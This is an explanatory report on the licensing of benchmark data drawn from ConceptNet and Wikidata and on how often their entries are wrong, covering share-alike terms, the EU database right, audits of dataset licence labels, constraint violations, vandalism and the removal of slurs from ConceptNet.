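CC BY 4.0 requires attribution but not share-alike, so it is more convenient for benchmark builders than a share-alike licence. Part of ConceptNet is available under CC BY 4.0.

### The licence field on each ConceptNet edge

According to ConceptNet's wiki page on copying, as revised in August 2017, the complete data is under CC BY-SA 4.0, but anyone may extract a subset and use it under CC BY 4.0 because the project tracks where its data came from. Earlier releases offered such a subset as "ConceptNet 5 Core", which left out data from Wikipedia, Wiktionary and DBpedia. Users of later versions have to extract the subset themselves.

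They can do so with a program that keeps only the edges whose licence field is `cc:by/4.0`. The sample edges in the table show how the licence field depends on the edge's source. The first is from ConceptNet's front page, the next two are from Hugging Face, and the last is from Inflianskas's *conceptnet-lite*, the documentation of a package for using ConceptNet offline.

| Edge | Source | Licence field |
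|---|---|---|
| (example, UsedFor, explain something) | Open Mind Common Sense | `cc:by/4.0` |
| (able, Antonym, cane) | Verbosity | `cc:by/4.0` |
| (Pittsburgh, PartOf, Pennsylvania) | WordNet | `cc:by/4.0` |
| (introvert, Antonym, extrovert) | Wiktionary | `cc:by-sa/4.0` |

The filter removes most of ConceptNet, because most edges come from Wiktionary, and leaves fewer than 3 million edges in version 5.5. But common-sense benchmarks hardly use the dictionary material it removes, and it keeps the volunteers' statements about what things are for and where they are found. LAMA took its ConceptNet sentences from Open Mind Common Sense, so it could probably have used the CC BY subset without losing anything. CommonsenseQA would probably have lost little, since almost half its questions come from AtLocation edges.

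The filter would do more harm to a benchmark of opposites. In the table, it keeps the nonsensical pair "able" and "cane" and discards the correct pair "introvert" and "extrovert". Open Mind Common Sense and the games have the freer licence, but they contributed many of the broken edges.

Users of the subset must still credit ConceptNet. If they copy WordNet edges, they should also include Princeton University's copyright notice and disclaimer, which WordNet's licence requires on every copy.

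### Does the law protect what a benchmark copies?

Whatever licence a database carries, copyright does not cover single facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France or that bridges are for crossing water. It can cover the way a person expresses a fact, so it could apply to a long or unusual sentence that a volunteer typed into Open Mind Common Sense. It is unlikely to apply to "Birds have feathers", because there is hardly any other way to say that.

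Copyright can protect a collection of facts if someone selected or arranged them creatively. The leading American case is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Feist, a directory publisher, had copied listings from the white pages of Rural, a telephone company. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names and telephone numbers are facts, listing them alphabetically takes no creativity, and the labour of gathering them does not create copyright.

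The threshold is low, though. Creative Commons contrasts the telephone book with a directory of Chinese-American businesses, which another American court found creative enough to protect. The same court held that a rival publisher had not infringed by copying hundreds of the listings, because it had arranged them differently. ConceptNet's makers probably used more judgement in choosing relations and merging sources than alphabetical order requires. But a benchmark that turns thousands of its word pairs into questions copies little of ConceptNet's arrangement.

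European Union law adds a right that has no equivalent in the United States. Directive 96/9/EC, adopted in 1996, protects investment in a database even if the database shows no creativity. A maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from taking a substantial part of them, or from repeatedly and systematically taking small parts if this harms the investment. The right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term.

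Article 11 of the directive limits the right to citizens or residents of an EU country and to companies that were formed under a member state's law and have their registered office, central administration or main place of business in the EU. The MIT Media Lab and Luminoso, which developed ConceptNet, are both American, so ConceptNet as a whole probably has no European database right. Parts of it might, because DBpedia started at universities in Berlin and Leipzig, and ConceptNet's credits include Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

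### The database right in CC BY-SA 4.0

Section 4 of CC BY-SA 4.0 applies where the database right does. It permits people to extract and reuse a substantial portion of a database, and requires attribution if they share that portion. If a benchmark builder puts a substantial portion into a new database, the new database counts as an adaptation, and so falls under the share-alike condition, only if the builder has a database right in it. The condition then covers the new database but not its individual contents.

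According to Creative Commons' *4.0/Sui generis database rights*, an archive of the drafting discussions, the database right applies only if the original database was made under the law of a country that has the right and the person copying is using the database in such a country. If either condition fails, only copyright matters.

The obligations under section 4 depend on where a benchmark's makers are based and where they copy the data. Suppose a European university had made ConceptNet, and teams in Paris and Boston each copied a substantial portion into a benchmark. If the Paris team had invested enough, it would have a database right in its benchmark and would have to release it under share-alike terms. The Boston team would have no such right, so section 4 would not require share-alike. If the Boston team did all its copying in the United States, it would not owe attribution under that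 section either. Creative Commons still recommends keeping the credits, because people who later use the benchmark in Europe may need them.

Lawyers disagree about several parts of what the licences require. Creative Commons says there is no clear rule for what makes a portion of a database "substantial". The portion's size and importance both count, and several small portions can add up to a substantial one. CommonsenseQA's 12,247 questions use roughly 25,000 ConceptNet edges, counting the three that each set of questions shares and one extra wrong option per question. That is about 0.1% of ConceptNet 5.5, but about a tenth of the 236,208 edges left after filtering for the benchmark. When Creative Commons was drafting version 4.0, it asked for views on whether share-alike would reach too far. A participant on the cc-europe mailing list (2013) thought it would not, and argued that even a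 tiny extract from a huge database could be substantial if it was important enough.

It is also unclear whether projects like ConceptNet have made the kind of investment that the EU database right protects. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about horse-racing data, that money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts, but money spent on creating data does not. Open Mind Common Sense asked volunteers to write new sentences, which could be seen either as creating data or as collecting knowledge that people already had. In 2021, in *CV-Online Latvia*, the court added that copying infringes the right only if it endangers the maker's chance of recovering the investment, which the makers of a free database would find hard to show.

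The licence version also matters, and ConceptNet's wiki page gives two. It puts the complete data under version 4.0, but the credit line users are asked to copy names version 3.0. Creative Commons explains that under 3.0, nobody has to follow the conditions if their copying involves only the database right. A benchmark builder in Paris who rearranged purely factual edges would therefore have no obligations under 3.0, but might have to give credit and share alike under 4.0. Version 4.0 is the safer assumption because the statement about the complete data is more direct than the credit line.

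### What builders and users owe

A benchmark made from Wikidata alone, such as PopQA, is the simplest case. Wikidata's licence imposes no conditions on releasing it, and the benchmark's builders can license the question templates as they like because they wrote them. It is still good practice to name Wikidata and give the date of the copy, since other researchers cannot otherwise trace a wrong answer to its source.

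Someone who only runs a benchmark also has no obligations to Wikidata, but has to follow the benchmark's own licence, which may forbid commercial use. According to Creative Commons, a non-commercial condition in a version 4.0 licence applies even to private use if copyright or a database right restricts that use. A company that tests a product on a benchmark with this condition may therefore break the licence without sharing anything.

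For a benchmark built on ConceptNet, the builders' duties depend on which edges they use. If all of the edges are under CC BY 4.0, the builders should credit ConceptNet, link to the licence and say that they turned the edges into questions. They can then choose their own licence for the benchmark. If they also use share-alike edges, the cautious choice is to release the benchmark under CC BY-SA 4.0. The law may well not require this, for the reasons above, but it places little burden on academic builders.

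Running a ConceptNet benchmark privately triggers neither condition, because both apply only to sharing. Publishing the scores does not trigger them either. According to Creative Commons, a report that summarises a database without reproducing its contents does not depend on the database right. Quoting a single entry does not depend on it either, so a paper can print a few sample questions.

Many benchmarks pair Wikidata triples with Wikipedia passages, either to test whether a model can find the answer in a text or, as in the T-REx part of LAMA, to keep the sentence in which a fact appears. These passages change the legal position because they are prose, which copyright plainly covers. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, so the builders must credit each article, usually with a link, and name the licence.

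An unaltered passage printed beside a question remains a separate work, so it keeps its licence and the questions can have another. Some benchmark builders rewrite passages, for example to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and check whether the model follows the text or its memory. A rewritten passage is an adaptation, which the builders must release under the same licence or a compatible one. Blanking out one word is probably too slight a change to create a new work, but the builders should still mention it. They can avoid most of these duties by releasing only the questions and each article's version number, so that users can download the text themselves.

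A person who runs a benchmark on their own computer has no duties under the licences. Sending the benchmark's passages to a company's model probably does not count as sharing them with the public either. Publishing full transcripts does count, so the passages in them need the same credit as in the benchmark.

| Source of the benchmark | Duties on release | Duties when only running it |
|---|---|---|
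| Wikidata alone | None | None towards Wikidata |
| ConceptNet, CC BY edges only | Credit, link to the licence, note of changes | None |
| All of ConceptNet | The same, and share-alike if the benchmark is an adaptation | None |
| Wikidata with Wikipedia passages | Credit and licence for each passage; share-alike for rewritten ones | None, unless transcripts with passages are published |

### Facts from Wikipedia under CC0

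Some critics dispute that Wikidata's data are free of conditions. Bots copied many of its statements from Wikipedia, mostly from infoboxes. Wikipedia's volunteers had contributed that material on the condition that people who reuse it give credit and share alike, but Wikidata offers it under CC0, which requires neither. The critics argue that Wikidata had no authority to remove the original licence, and that every benchmark built on Wikidata benefits from its removal.

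The usual reply is that the volunteers had no copyright to waive, because copyright does not cover facts such as a town's population, whether they appear in an infobox or a database. A bot that copies only the number copies nothing that the share-alike licence protects.

The database right does not support the objection. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is American and so probably does not qualify for the right. Until June 2023 Wikipedia also used version 3.0 of the licence, which sets no conditions on copying that involves only the database right. The critics could answer that the international form of version 3.0 does not license the database right at all, so a bot's owner would have needed separate permission from anyone who held it. Creative Commons' *4.0/License subject matter* records this criticism of version 3.0. But someone would first have to show that the database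 has an eligible European maker.

The legal reply is sound for facts copied from Wikipedia. It is weaker for data that bots have copied in bulk from other databases, such as the catalogues of European libraries and museums. The owners of those databases may hold a database right, which Wikidata cannot waive for them by applying CC0. A builder who uses Wikidata's "truthy" export cannot check where a statement came from, because that export omits references. The practical risk is small, since a benchmark of a few thousand questions seldom takes much from any one catalogue.

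The complaint about credit is partly moral, and the legal reply does not address that part. If a statement came from Wikipedia, Wikidata's editors record this in its references. The truthy export also omits those references, so most benchmarks do not mention the volunteers who first found a fact.

### The labels on ConceptNet, LAMA and CommonsenseQA

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptnet5* gives two different licences for ConceptNet, and neither matches the one on the project's own site, CC BY-SA 4.0. The card's tag, which search tools read, is CC BY 4.0, while its text says CC BY-SA 3.0. The tag is right for the volunteers' edges but wrong for the dataset as a whole, which has 34 million rows, most of them probably from Wiktionary. A researcher who searched Hugging Face for data without a share-alike condition would find the dataset and could easily use all of it. The card also describes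 the licence field of the edges as "mostly cc-4.0", which doesn't specify whether share-alike applies.

Some people who repackage ConceptNet avoid this mistake. Inflianskas puts the conceptnet-lite software under the Apache licence and states that the accompanying database file remains under CC BY-SA 4.0. Curiosity (2021) releases the code of its software package under the MIT licence and includes ConceptNet's notice that "the code license does not apply to the data that it outputs".

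LAMA's GitHub repository states CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use and is stricter than the licence of any source discussed here. This restriction is allowed for the Wikidata triples, and for the Open Mind Common Sense sentences if LAMA credits ConceptNet. The Wikipedia sentences in the T-REx part have a share-alike licence, so nobody may add a non-commercial condition to them. The stated licence is correct only if it covers what LAMA's builders wrote themselves, such as the templates. Companies may still use the Wikipedia sentences commercially under the sentences' own licence.

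CommonsenseQA appears on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which has no share-alike condition. This is probably not a breach, though it would be if the benchmark were an adaptation of the whole of ConceptNet. Paid workers wrote the questions, and the material taken directly from ConceptNet is mostly single words and short phrases. The EU database right is also unlikely to apply, because the benchmark's builders worked in Israel and ConceptNet's makers in the United States. Most of the edges were probably available under CC BY anyway. But the MIT label doesn't show that ConceptNet was used, and ConceptNet's makers ask for credit with or without share-alike.

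PopQA's triples come from Wikidata, so no licence that its builders choose could conflict with its source. It is the only one of these benchmarks whose stated licence a researcher can rely on without checking further.

### Audits of dataset licences

Larger studies suggest that wrong or missing licence labels are common. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early audit, examined 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant. Annotators looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had given it, separately from the licence of any accompanying code, and compared it with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their data. The audit left out datasets related to common benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

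On each of the three sites, about 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. After the annotators searched for licences, 31% of the datasets still had none. Hugging Face's licence category, such as commercial or non-commercial use, matched the annotators' category for 35% of the datasets and was too permissive for 27%.

That last figure covers 505 datasets. For 217 of them, Hugging Face had no licence on record, while the creators had forbidden commercial use. For another 164, the site's label allowed commercial use but the annotators found no licence. Only 122 datasets, or 7% of all those examined, had a label that allowed commercial use against the creators' stated wishes. Missing labels were thus a much bigger problem than false ones. Mahari and colleagues think many of the overly permissive labels arose because people mistook the code's licence for the data's.

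Even a licence label that matches the creators' choice may not reflect the terms of the sources they used. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, built an AI system that traces a dataset back through its sources, their sources, and so on. The system found 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, but only 605 of them (21%) still seemed safe to use commercially after it took their sources into account.

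The method is deliberately cautious. The system gives each dataset and each source a score from 1 to 5 on a list of legal criteria, with 5 as the safest. The overall score is

R = Σ w(c) × min R(c, d)

where w(c) is the weight of criterion c, and the minimum is the lowest score that the dataset or any of its sources d received on that criterion. One risky source therefore lowers the score as much as ten would, however little the dataset takes from it. UltraFeedback, a dataset under the MIT licence, falls from low to high risk because its sources include GPT-4 and text collected from the open web. The figure of 21% is an estimate of risk, and it does not mean that the other 79% broke the law. The system also missed nearly a fifth of the sources in a test, though human experts missed more than a third.

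A licence label can also be correct but incomplete. The MIT licence and others like it allow almost any use, as long as anyone who passes on the work includes the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for both in 1,015 Hugging Face datasets with such labels. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of them, and only 2.3% had both. Among applications on GitHub, where programmers have long included a licence file, 74.2% had both. Jewitt and colleagues argue that, without the text, it is legally uncertain what the creators have permitted. A creator who chose the label would find it hard to sue someone for relying on it, but a later user has no copyright notice to pass on. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, only 28% kept the notice.

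Projects rarely keep share-alike conditions when they reuse data from other projects. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. Models trained on share-alike datasets had a share-alike licence in only 3.9% of cases. Licences also change when people build new models from existing ones. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), developers who change the licence of Google's Gemma models, which restricts some uses, most often switch to the Apache and MIT licences, which do not.

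*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no stated licence. Where all three had one, a dataset's share-alike condition reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%), while licences without such conditions did so in 95.1%. Of the 4,849 chains that began with the Wikipedia dataset, only 86 kept both of its licence categories through to the application.

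These figures count changed labels, which are not always breaches. A model has to carry a share-alike licence only if it is legally an adaptation of its training data, and courts have not settled whether it is. The sample is also biased in an unknown direction, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The more relevant finding for benchmarks is that people who reuse a dataset seldom pass on its conditions. Someone who repackages a ConceptNet benchmark, or adds its questions to a larger collection, is likely to see only the latest label, and the edges' own licence fields will usually be gone by then.

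## How often are the entries themselves wrong?

Wikidata's error rate depends mostly on the property. When one benchmark builder checked obscure entries against other sources, all the river mouths were right, but three quarters of the company headquarters were wrong. The larger studies of Wikidata mostly count entries that break its rules, and many of those entries are true. For ConceptNet, one cited figure is that people judged 15.5% of its edges "false" or "vague", probably in 2012.

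### Looking the facts up

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how large a language model is from the number of obscure facts it knows. Its harder questions include 557 from Wikidata. After a first round of testing, the paper's author checked the answers against Wikipedia and primary sources and made 119 changes. Four corrected an answer, 64 reworded an ambiguous question, and 51 replaced a question because the entry was false, the question was too vague or the answer was in dispute. The audit therefore found false entries behind at most 55 of the 557 questions (10%), and probably far fewer.

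While looking for replacements, the author recorded how often each kind of fact passed a check on the web.

| Wikidata property | Passed | Usual reason for failing |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | about 95% | The author's own program had copied the wrong date |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Several states claim the place |
| Film director | 67–100% | Several films share the title |
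| Founder | 75% | An organisation appears in place of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% | The foundry appears in place of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the story appears in place of the screenwriter |
| Headquarters | 25% | The company has moved |

Not all of these failures are errors in Wikidata. Most of the wrong founding years came from the author's program, and a true entry about a film makes a bad question when several films share the title. Most of the headquarters entries were once correct but are now out of date.

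The failures for founders, sculptures and screenwriters come from errors in Wikidata itself, and they follow a pattern in which editors use a property with a related but different meaning. Wikidata listed Susse Frères, the foundry that cast Alberto Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I*, as the sculpture's creator. For the film *Lady Snowblood*, it listed the illustrator of the original manga as the screenwriter. A benchmark builder who uses one of these properties will probably meet the same mistake many times. Isolated errors are harder to predict, such as the founding year of Makran Medical College, which was 2015 in Wikidata but is 2017 in Wikipedia.

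The percentages are rough, because the author made only about a dozen checks for each kind of fact. If 3 out of 12 headquarters passed, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The sample also favoured errors, because the author was looking for questions that hardly any model could answer. When an entry is false, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Those questions were much easier once the author had corrected the false answers. Obscure entries in general are therefore probably more accurate than the table suggests.

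Pass rates differ substantially between properties. In four rounds that drew on a wide mix of properties, 72 of 108 facts passed the check. In two rounds limited to the most reliable properties, 29 of 30 passed.

Looking up the fact does not settle whether some entries are wrong, because calling them false would mean taking a side in a territorial dispute. Wikidata placed Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it. It placed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, in Ukraine. Most states recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, but Russia has occupied it since 2014.

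### Footballers on loan

An entry can also record a correct fact with the wrong dates. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata's records of countries, companies, organisations and athletes to test whether models could identify what was true at a given time. They found that the athletes' dates were often inaccurate, and that the recorded values could become "chaotic" when a footballer was on loan.

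A player on loan stays under contract to one club while playing for another. Two statements may then cover the same months, or an editor may give the first an end date that is too early. A query for the player's club on a certain day can return two answers, none, or the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues replaced this part of the data with career records from Sofascore, a sports website. They kept Wikidata for the other three groups, but updated some values by hand from Wikipedia.

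Their experience shows that the dates are a problem, but they don't report how many were wrong. It also shows that whether an entry is accurate enough depends on what a benchmark asks. A footballer's list of clubs may be correct for the question "Which clubs has this player played for?" but useless for a question about the player's club in March 2019 if the dates are wrong.

### Why a reference is not proof

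A builder who keeps only statements with references, which look safer, may still include errors. The source may be wrong, or it may be about something else with the same name.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives an example of the second problem. The paper also tests whether models recognise computer scientists, and takes their citation counts from OpenAlex, a free database of research papers. OpenAlex credited two little-known researchers with about 45,000 citations each that belonged to people of the same name in other fields. If a bot copied one of those counts into Wikidata and cited OpenAlex, the number would be false even though the reference was accurate.

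References can also fail to support the statement at all, for example when an editor changes the value and leaves the old reference in place. The only way to find such cases is to compare the statement with the source, so a program that only counts references will miss them.

### Entries that break Wikidata's rules

Wikidata has more than a billion statements, too many to check by hand, so researchers use programs to test them all against the constraints that editors have written for its properties. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) tested five types of constraint on a copy from around the end of 2020. The shares in the table combine constraints that editors treat as mandatory, normal or only suggested.

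| Constraint | What it requires, by example | Statements tested | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Only people, characters, animals and the like have an occupation | 513 million | 0.7% |
| Value type | The occupation itself is an occupation or profession | 182 million | 0.6% |
| Required statement | Anything with an occupation also has a statement of what it is | 303 million | 1.5% |
| Inverse | If A is part of B, then B lists A as a part | 9.4 million | 3.2% |
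| Symmetric | If A is married to B, then B is married to A | 7.1 million | 1.9% |

Statements broke mandatory constraints much less often than average. Only 0.08% of the statements under a mandatory type constraint broke it, compared with 20% of those under a suggested one.

The number of violations has since grown, along with Wikidata itself. Shenoy and colleagues found about 4.8 million violations of the two type constraints, and *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026) counts about 6 million type violations. If the two counts cover the same constraints, the share has stayed at around 0.4% of all statements.

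Many of these statements are true and violate a constraint only because the constraint is incomplete. Peng and colleagues give the example of (Max, notable work, *The Mask*). Max is an animal actor, and the constraint on *notable work* did not allow for individual animals. All 64 statements using the property *towards* violated its constraint, which requires the subject to be a transport stop. Nearly half of them used the property for veins, to record which way the blood flows. Shenoy and colleagues suggest changing this constraint rather than the statements.

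False statements can also satisfy the constraints, as when an entry gives the wrong founding year for a company or the wrong club for a footballer. The count of violations therefore measures whether entries have the expected form, and is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of false statements.

The result depends heavily on how strict the rules are. Peng and colleagues simplified Wikidata's classes and constraints, then removed every fact that did not fit, 7% of the roughly 450 million they started with. They had already left out scholarly articles, catalogue numbers and anything without an English name. The 7% includes facts about things that lacked a suitable class, so it does not measure the share of Wikidata that is false.

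Editors sometimes misuse qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout counted 1,357 properties that are allowed as qualifiers, and another 881 that editors had used as qualifiers although a constraint reserves them for other purposes. A detail stored this way may well be correct, but a program that searches only the approved qualifiers will miss it.

### Mistakes in the classes

The most alarming percentages come from studies of how Wikidata sorts things into classes. Wikidata uses the property *instance of* to link a particular thing to its kind, as in (Chemical Markup Language, instance of, markup language), and *subclass of* to link a narrower kind to a broader one, as in (girder bridge, subclass of, bridge). Editors often confuse the two. Chemical Markup Language was once entered as a subclass of markup language, and Shenoy and colleagues found 444,000 cases in which someone had replaced a *subclass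 of* link with *instance of*.

Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, drew 100 random items from each of six fields, repeated this five times, and examined the class links around every item. In most fields at least 40% of the items had a fault, and in some, such as genetics and geography, 80% to nearly 100% did.

Those numbers come from a very strict standard, which counts an item as faulty if it is both an instance and a class, though a gene, for example, can reasonably be seen as either. Zhao and Takeda themselves call it "impractical and theoretically unfounded" to treat every such item as an error, and they then developed a score for how serious the confusion is.

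Some errors are serious. In May 2026, anyone who followed the *subclass of* links upwards from "film" eventually reached "condition". Peng and colleagues traced this to a single bad link, which made "video work", a kind of work, a subclass of "video recording", a technique. They also found 36 loops, in which a class is indirectly a subclass of itself, and 511,000 redundant links.

These classification errors don't much affect a question about who directed a film, because the program never uses the classes above "film". They matter more when a program uses classes to choose subjects or wrong answer options. A request for "any kind of condition" would then return films, and a request for all members of a class would miss items that editors had filed elsewhere.

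### What editors have already removed

Another way to estimate errors is to count the statements that Wikidata's editors have removed. Shenoy and colleagues compared 311 weekly copies and found 76.5 million statements that editors had removed since October 2014 and not put back. But editors often removed statements for reasons other than error. More than 20 million of these statements disappeared when editors merged two items about the same thing. Of the dates that editors removed, 61.5% came back as the same date in a different format.

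Editors had also marked about 10 million statements as deprecated, or 0.9% of the total at the time. Around 90% of these used five properties, nearly all about stars and galaxies, such as a star's distance from Earth. Outside astronomy, about one statement in a thousand was deprecated. The difference probably reflects habits more than accuracy, because people who work on astronomical data tend to deprecate a superseded measurement where others would delete it.

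Both counts record repairs, so they are weak evidence of how many errors remain, but they suggest that editors choose the right statements to correct. A third of the removed statements subject to a mandatory type constraint had violated it, about 400 times the rate among the statements that stayed. Deprecated statements do little harm to benchmarks because the truthy export leaves them out.

### Vandalism

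Some false entries are deliberate. Researchers have studied vandalism on Wikidata since at least 2015, when the first large collection of labelled edits appeared, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025). Nobody can read every edit. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports that people were making about two edits a second in 2017, which is over 170,000 a day without counting bots.

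Researchers identify vandalism in Wikidata partly by simple rules, such as whether another editor undid the change, so they miss vandalism that nobody noticed. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017), a report on a competition to build detectors, estimates that the rules missed vandalism in about 1% of edits, or some 800,000 over Wikidata's history up to then. If each of these edits had damaged a different statement and none had been repaired, they would affect only about 0.05% of today's statements, not counting any vandalism missed in the nine years since.

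Until early 2015, most vandalism affected labels, descriptions and aliases rather than statements. *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2017) reports that this vandalism then fell sharply, probably because Wikidata had taken some countermeasure. Labels and aliases matter to benchmarks because they supply the names in the questions and the accepted spellings of the answers.

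The number of bad edits in a copy of Wikidata taken on any given day depends on how many are made per day and how long each lasts on average. One bad edit that lasts a year adds 365 days of false information, compared with about four days for a hundred edits that each last an hour. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that roughly 35% of reversed edits to English Wikipedia, which has more readers to spot mistakes than Wikidata, had stood for more than 30 minutes. This figure leaves out bad edits that nobody reversed, which do the most harm to a benchmark.

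### Missing entries

A missing entry is not a false one, but a program that treats it as a "no" will produce a false answer. Some gaps are easy to detect. If Wikidata records that A is married to B but not that B is married to A, this violates the symmetric constraint. Shenoy and colleagues found over 130,000 violations of that constraint and about 300,000 of the inverse constraint. But a program cannot tell whether the second statement is missing or the first is wrong.

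The inverse constraint exists because Wikidata often stores one fact in two places. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, lists pairs such as *parent* and *child*, and *award received* and *recipient*. It also notes that Wikidata stores the number of a person's children separately from the list of those children. An editor who updates one but not the other creates a contradiction, such as Charlie Chaplin having six children in one place and nine in the other.

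Most missing entries do not violate any constraint. If a film has two producers and Wikidata names only one, nothing in the data indicates that there should be another. Zhu and colleagues had this problem when they wanted to ask about dates before a country or company existed. Wikidata's records did not always go back to the beginning, so they looked up the earliest dates by hand.

### Where the 15.5% for ConceptNet comes from

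In *From Knowledge Augmentation to Multi-tasking*, a thesis on chatbots, Young (2022) warns that ConceptNet is noisy and reports that human evaluators considered 15.5% of its assertions, or edges, "false" or "vague". The figure comes from earlier work, most likely *Representing General Relational Knowledge in ConceptNet 5* (2012), in which Speer and Havasi, two of ConceptNet's makers, presented version 5 and evaluated its coverage and accuracy.

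If that is right, the figure is about seven years older than the ready-made file that most researchers now download, and ConceptNet's content changed considerably in between. The figure also combines false edges, which are a bad basis for a question, with vague ones such as (tire, RelatedTo, clothes), which may just be useless.

A single average error rate is especially unhelpful for a collection as mixed as ConceptNet. Wiktionary supplied 86% of the edges in version 5.5, and common-sense benchmarks hardly use them. If 15.5% of all edges in that version were faulty and the rate for Wiktionary's edges was 15%, the rate for everything else would be about 19%. If Wiktionary's rate was 10%, the rate for the rest would be 49%. The same average could therefore mean that volunteers' edges are mostly sound or that about half of them are wrong.

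### How a sensible sentence becomes a bad edge

ConceptNet's volunteers typed sentences, and a program turned them into edges by matching each one to a pattern. The pattern "___ are ___", for example, stands for the relation IsA. Diochnos (2013), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Large Network Analysis*, checked whether edges had the same relation as their patterns in ConceptNet 4, an earlier version with 566,094 English edges, and found 833 that did not.

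In one of these cases, the program matched the sentence "bread knives are for cutting bread" to the pattern "___ are ___", which would make a bread knife a kind of "for cutting bread". But the edge has the right relation, UsedFor. In another 2,480 cases, the pattern and the edge differed on how often something is true. For example, the edge that places milk in the refrigerator came with a pattern marked "not".

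In both of these examples the edge is fine and only the record of its origin is wrong. The edge (something, AtLocation, to) is meaningless, but it passed the same test because it agrees with the pattern of its source sentence, "Somewhere something can be is next to". Like Wikidata's constraints, checks of this kind can flag a true entry and let a meaningless one through.

Other errors arise because ConceptNet often stores words without separating their meanings. Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, studied chains of edges connecting words. A standard method linked "lead" to "poison" through "take" and then "give". Each step may be defensible, but the chain starts from the verb "lead", while the sensible connection is through the poisonous metal. Even a single edge can rest on a confusion, such as the one relating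 "tire" to "tier".

An entry can also be wrong because its relation is too strong. In one ConceptNet edge, popcorn is required for watching a film. Zhou and colleagues think the edge is useful in part, since people do associate the two, but popcorn is not required. A person would read the edge charitably, but a program that turned it into the question "What do you need in order to watch a film?" would mark "a screen" wrong.

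### Slurs and stereotypes

ConceptNet made some accurate Wiktionary entries harmful by removing their context. A Wiktionary entry can label a word as an insult, define it and give reasons to avoid it, but ConceptNet's program kept only the link between the insult and the ordinary word. Speer explained in 2020 that because the link works in both directions, looking up the ordinary word could bring up a list of hateful synonyms.

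To address this, version 5.8 left out definitions that Wiktionary had given labels such as "offensive" or "slur". Speer also extended a manual list of edges to exclude, to cover words that Wiktionary had not labelled consistently. Earlier versions had already filtered out some bad answers from the game Verbosity and the work of a few unhelpful volunteers.

Speer read many of the results, but not all, and could read them only in English. The larger problem for benchmarks is that the ready-made file stopped at version 5.7, so researchers who used it got ConceptNet without the new filter.

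Stereotypes are harder to remove, because no dictionary labels them. Speer's team added a step that reduces them in Numberbatch, a set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) made partly from ConceptNet. Word embeddings tend to pick up prejudices from the way people write. In an outside test, Chris Sweeney and Maryam Najafian compared how strongly different embeddings connect nationalities and religions with positive and negative words. Speer reports that these associations were more equal across groups in Numberbatch than in the other embeddings, but agrees that this kind of correction is not enough.

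That correction changes the embeddings but not the edges, so questions made from the edges still reflect whatever the volunteers typed. Keeping only high-weight edges might even make the problem worse, because several people are likely to have typed the same common stereotype.

### When is a generalisation wrong?

A ConceptNet edge is false if what it describes is not typical, but people disagree about how often something must happen to be typical. Raters who accept anything that sometimes happens will find far fewer errors than raters who require it to happen nearly always. The 15.5% figure therefore depends partly on who the raters were and how they were asked.

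Zhou and colleagues designed their study around this difficulty. They expected people to have different thresholds for what sounds natural, and to become more lenient after seeing a lot of nonsense. So they showed each person two chains of edges and asked only which was more natural. Their model gives every chain a score m, and the probability that a person prefers the first chain to the second is

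e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂)

People's answers agreed well. The scores can rank the chains from best to worst, but adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so there is no score below which a chain counts as wrong. The method therefore avoids having to set a threshold, but it can't give an error rate.

Most Wikidata statements can be tested more strictly than ConceptNet's, because two careful people with the same sources should reach the same verdict, except on matters such as disputed islands. An error rate for Wikidata therefore estimates how often its entries are wrong, while one for ConceptNet estimates how often a particular group of people would object to them. An average of the two rates would have no clear meaning, and even the separate averages hide most of what a benchmark builder needs to know. For someone writing questions about screenwriters, the 50%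 failure rate in a check of that topic matters more than the rate for Wikidata as a whole.

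## How do entries and gold answers go out of date?

A gold answer becomes outdated when the fact behind it changes after the benchmark's builders have copied it. Wikidata's editors can record the change, but their edit doesn't update existing copies. Many questions are about things that never change, so the share of outdated answers in a whole benchmark is often small. According to figures in *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one answer in ten was outdated by July 2025 in each of five popular question sets.

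### Four dates and one question

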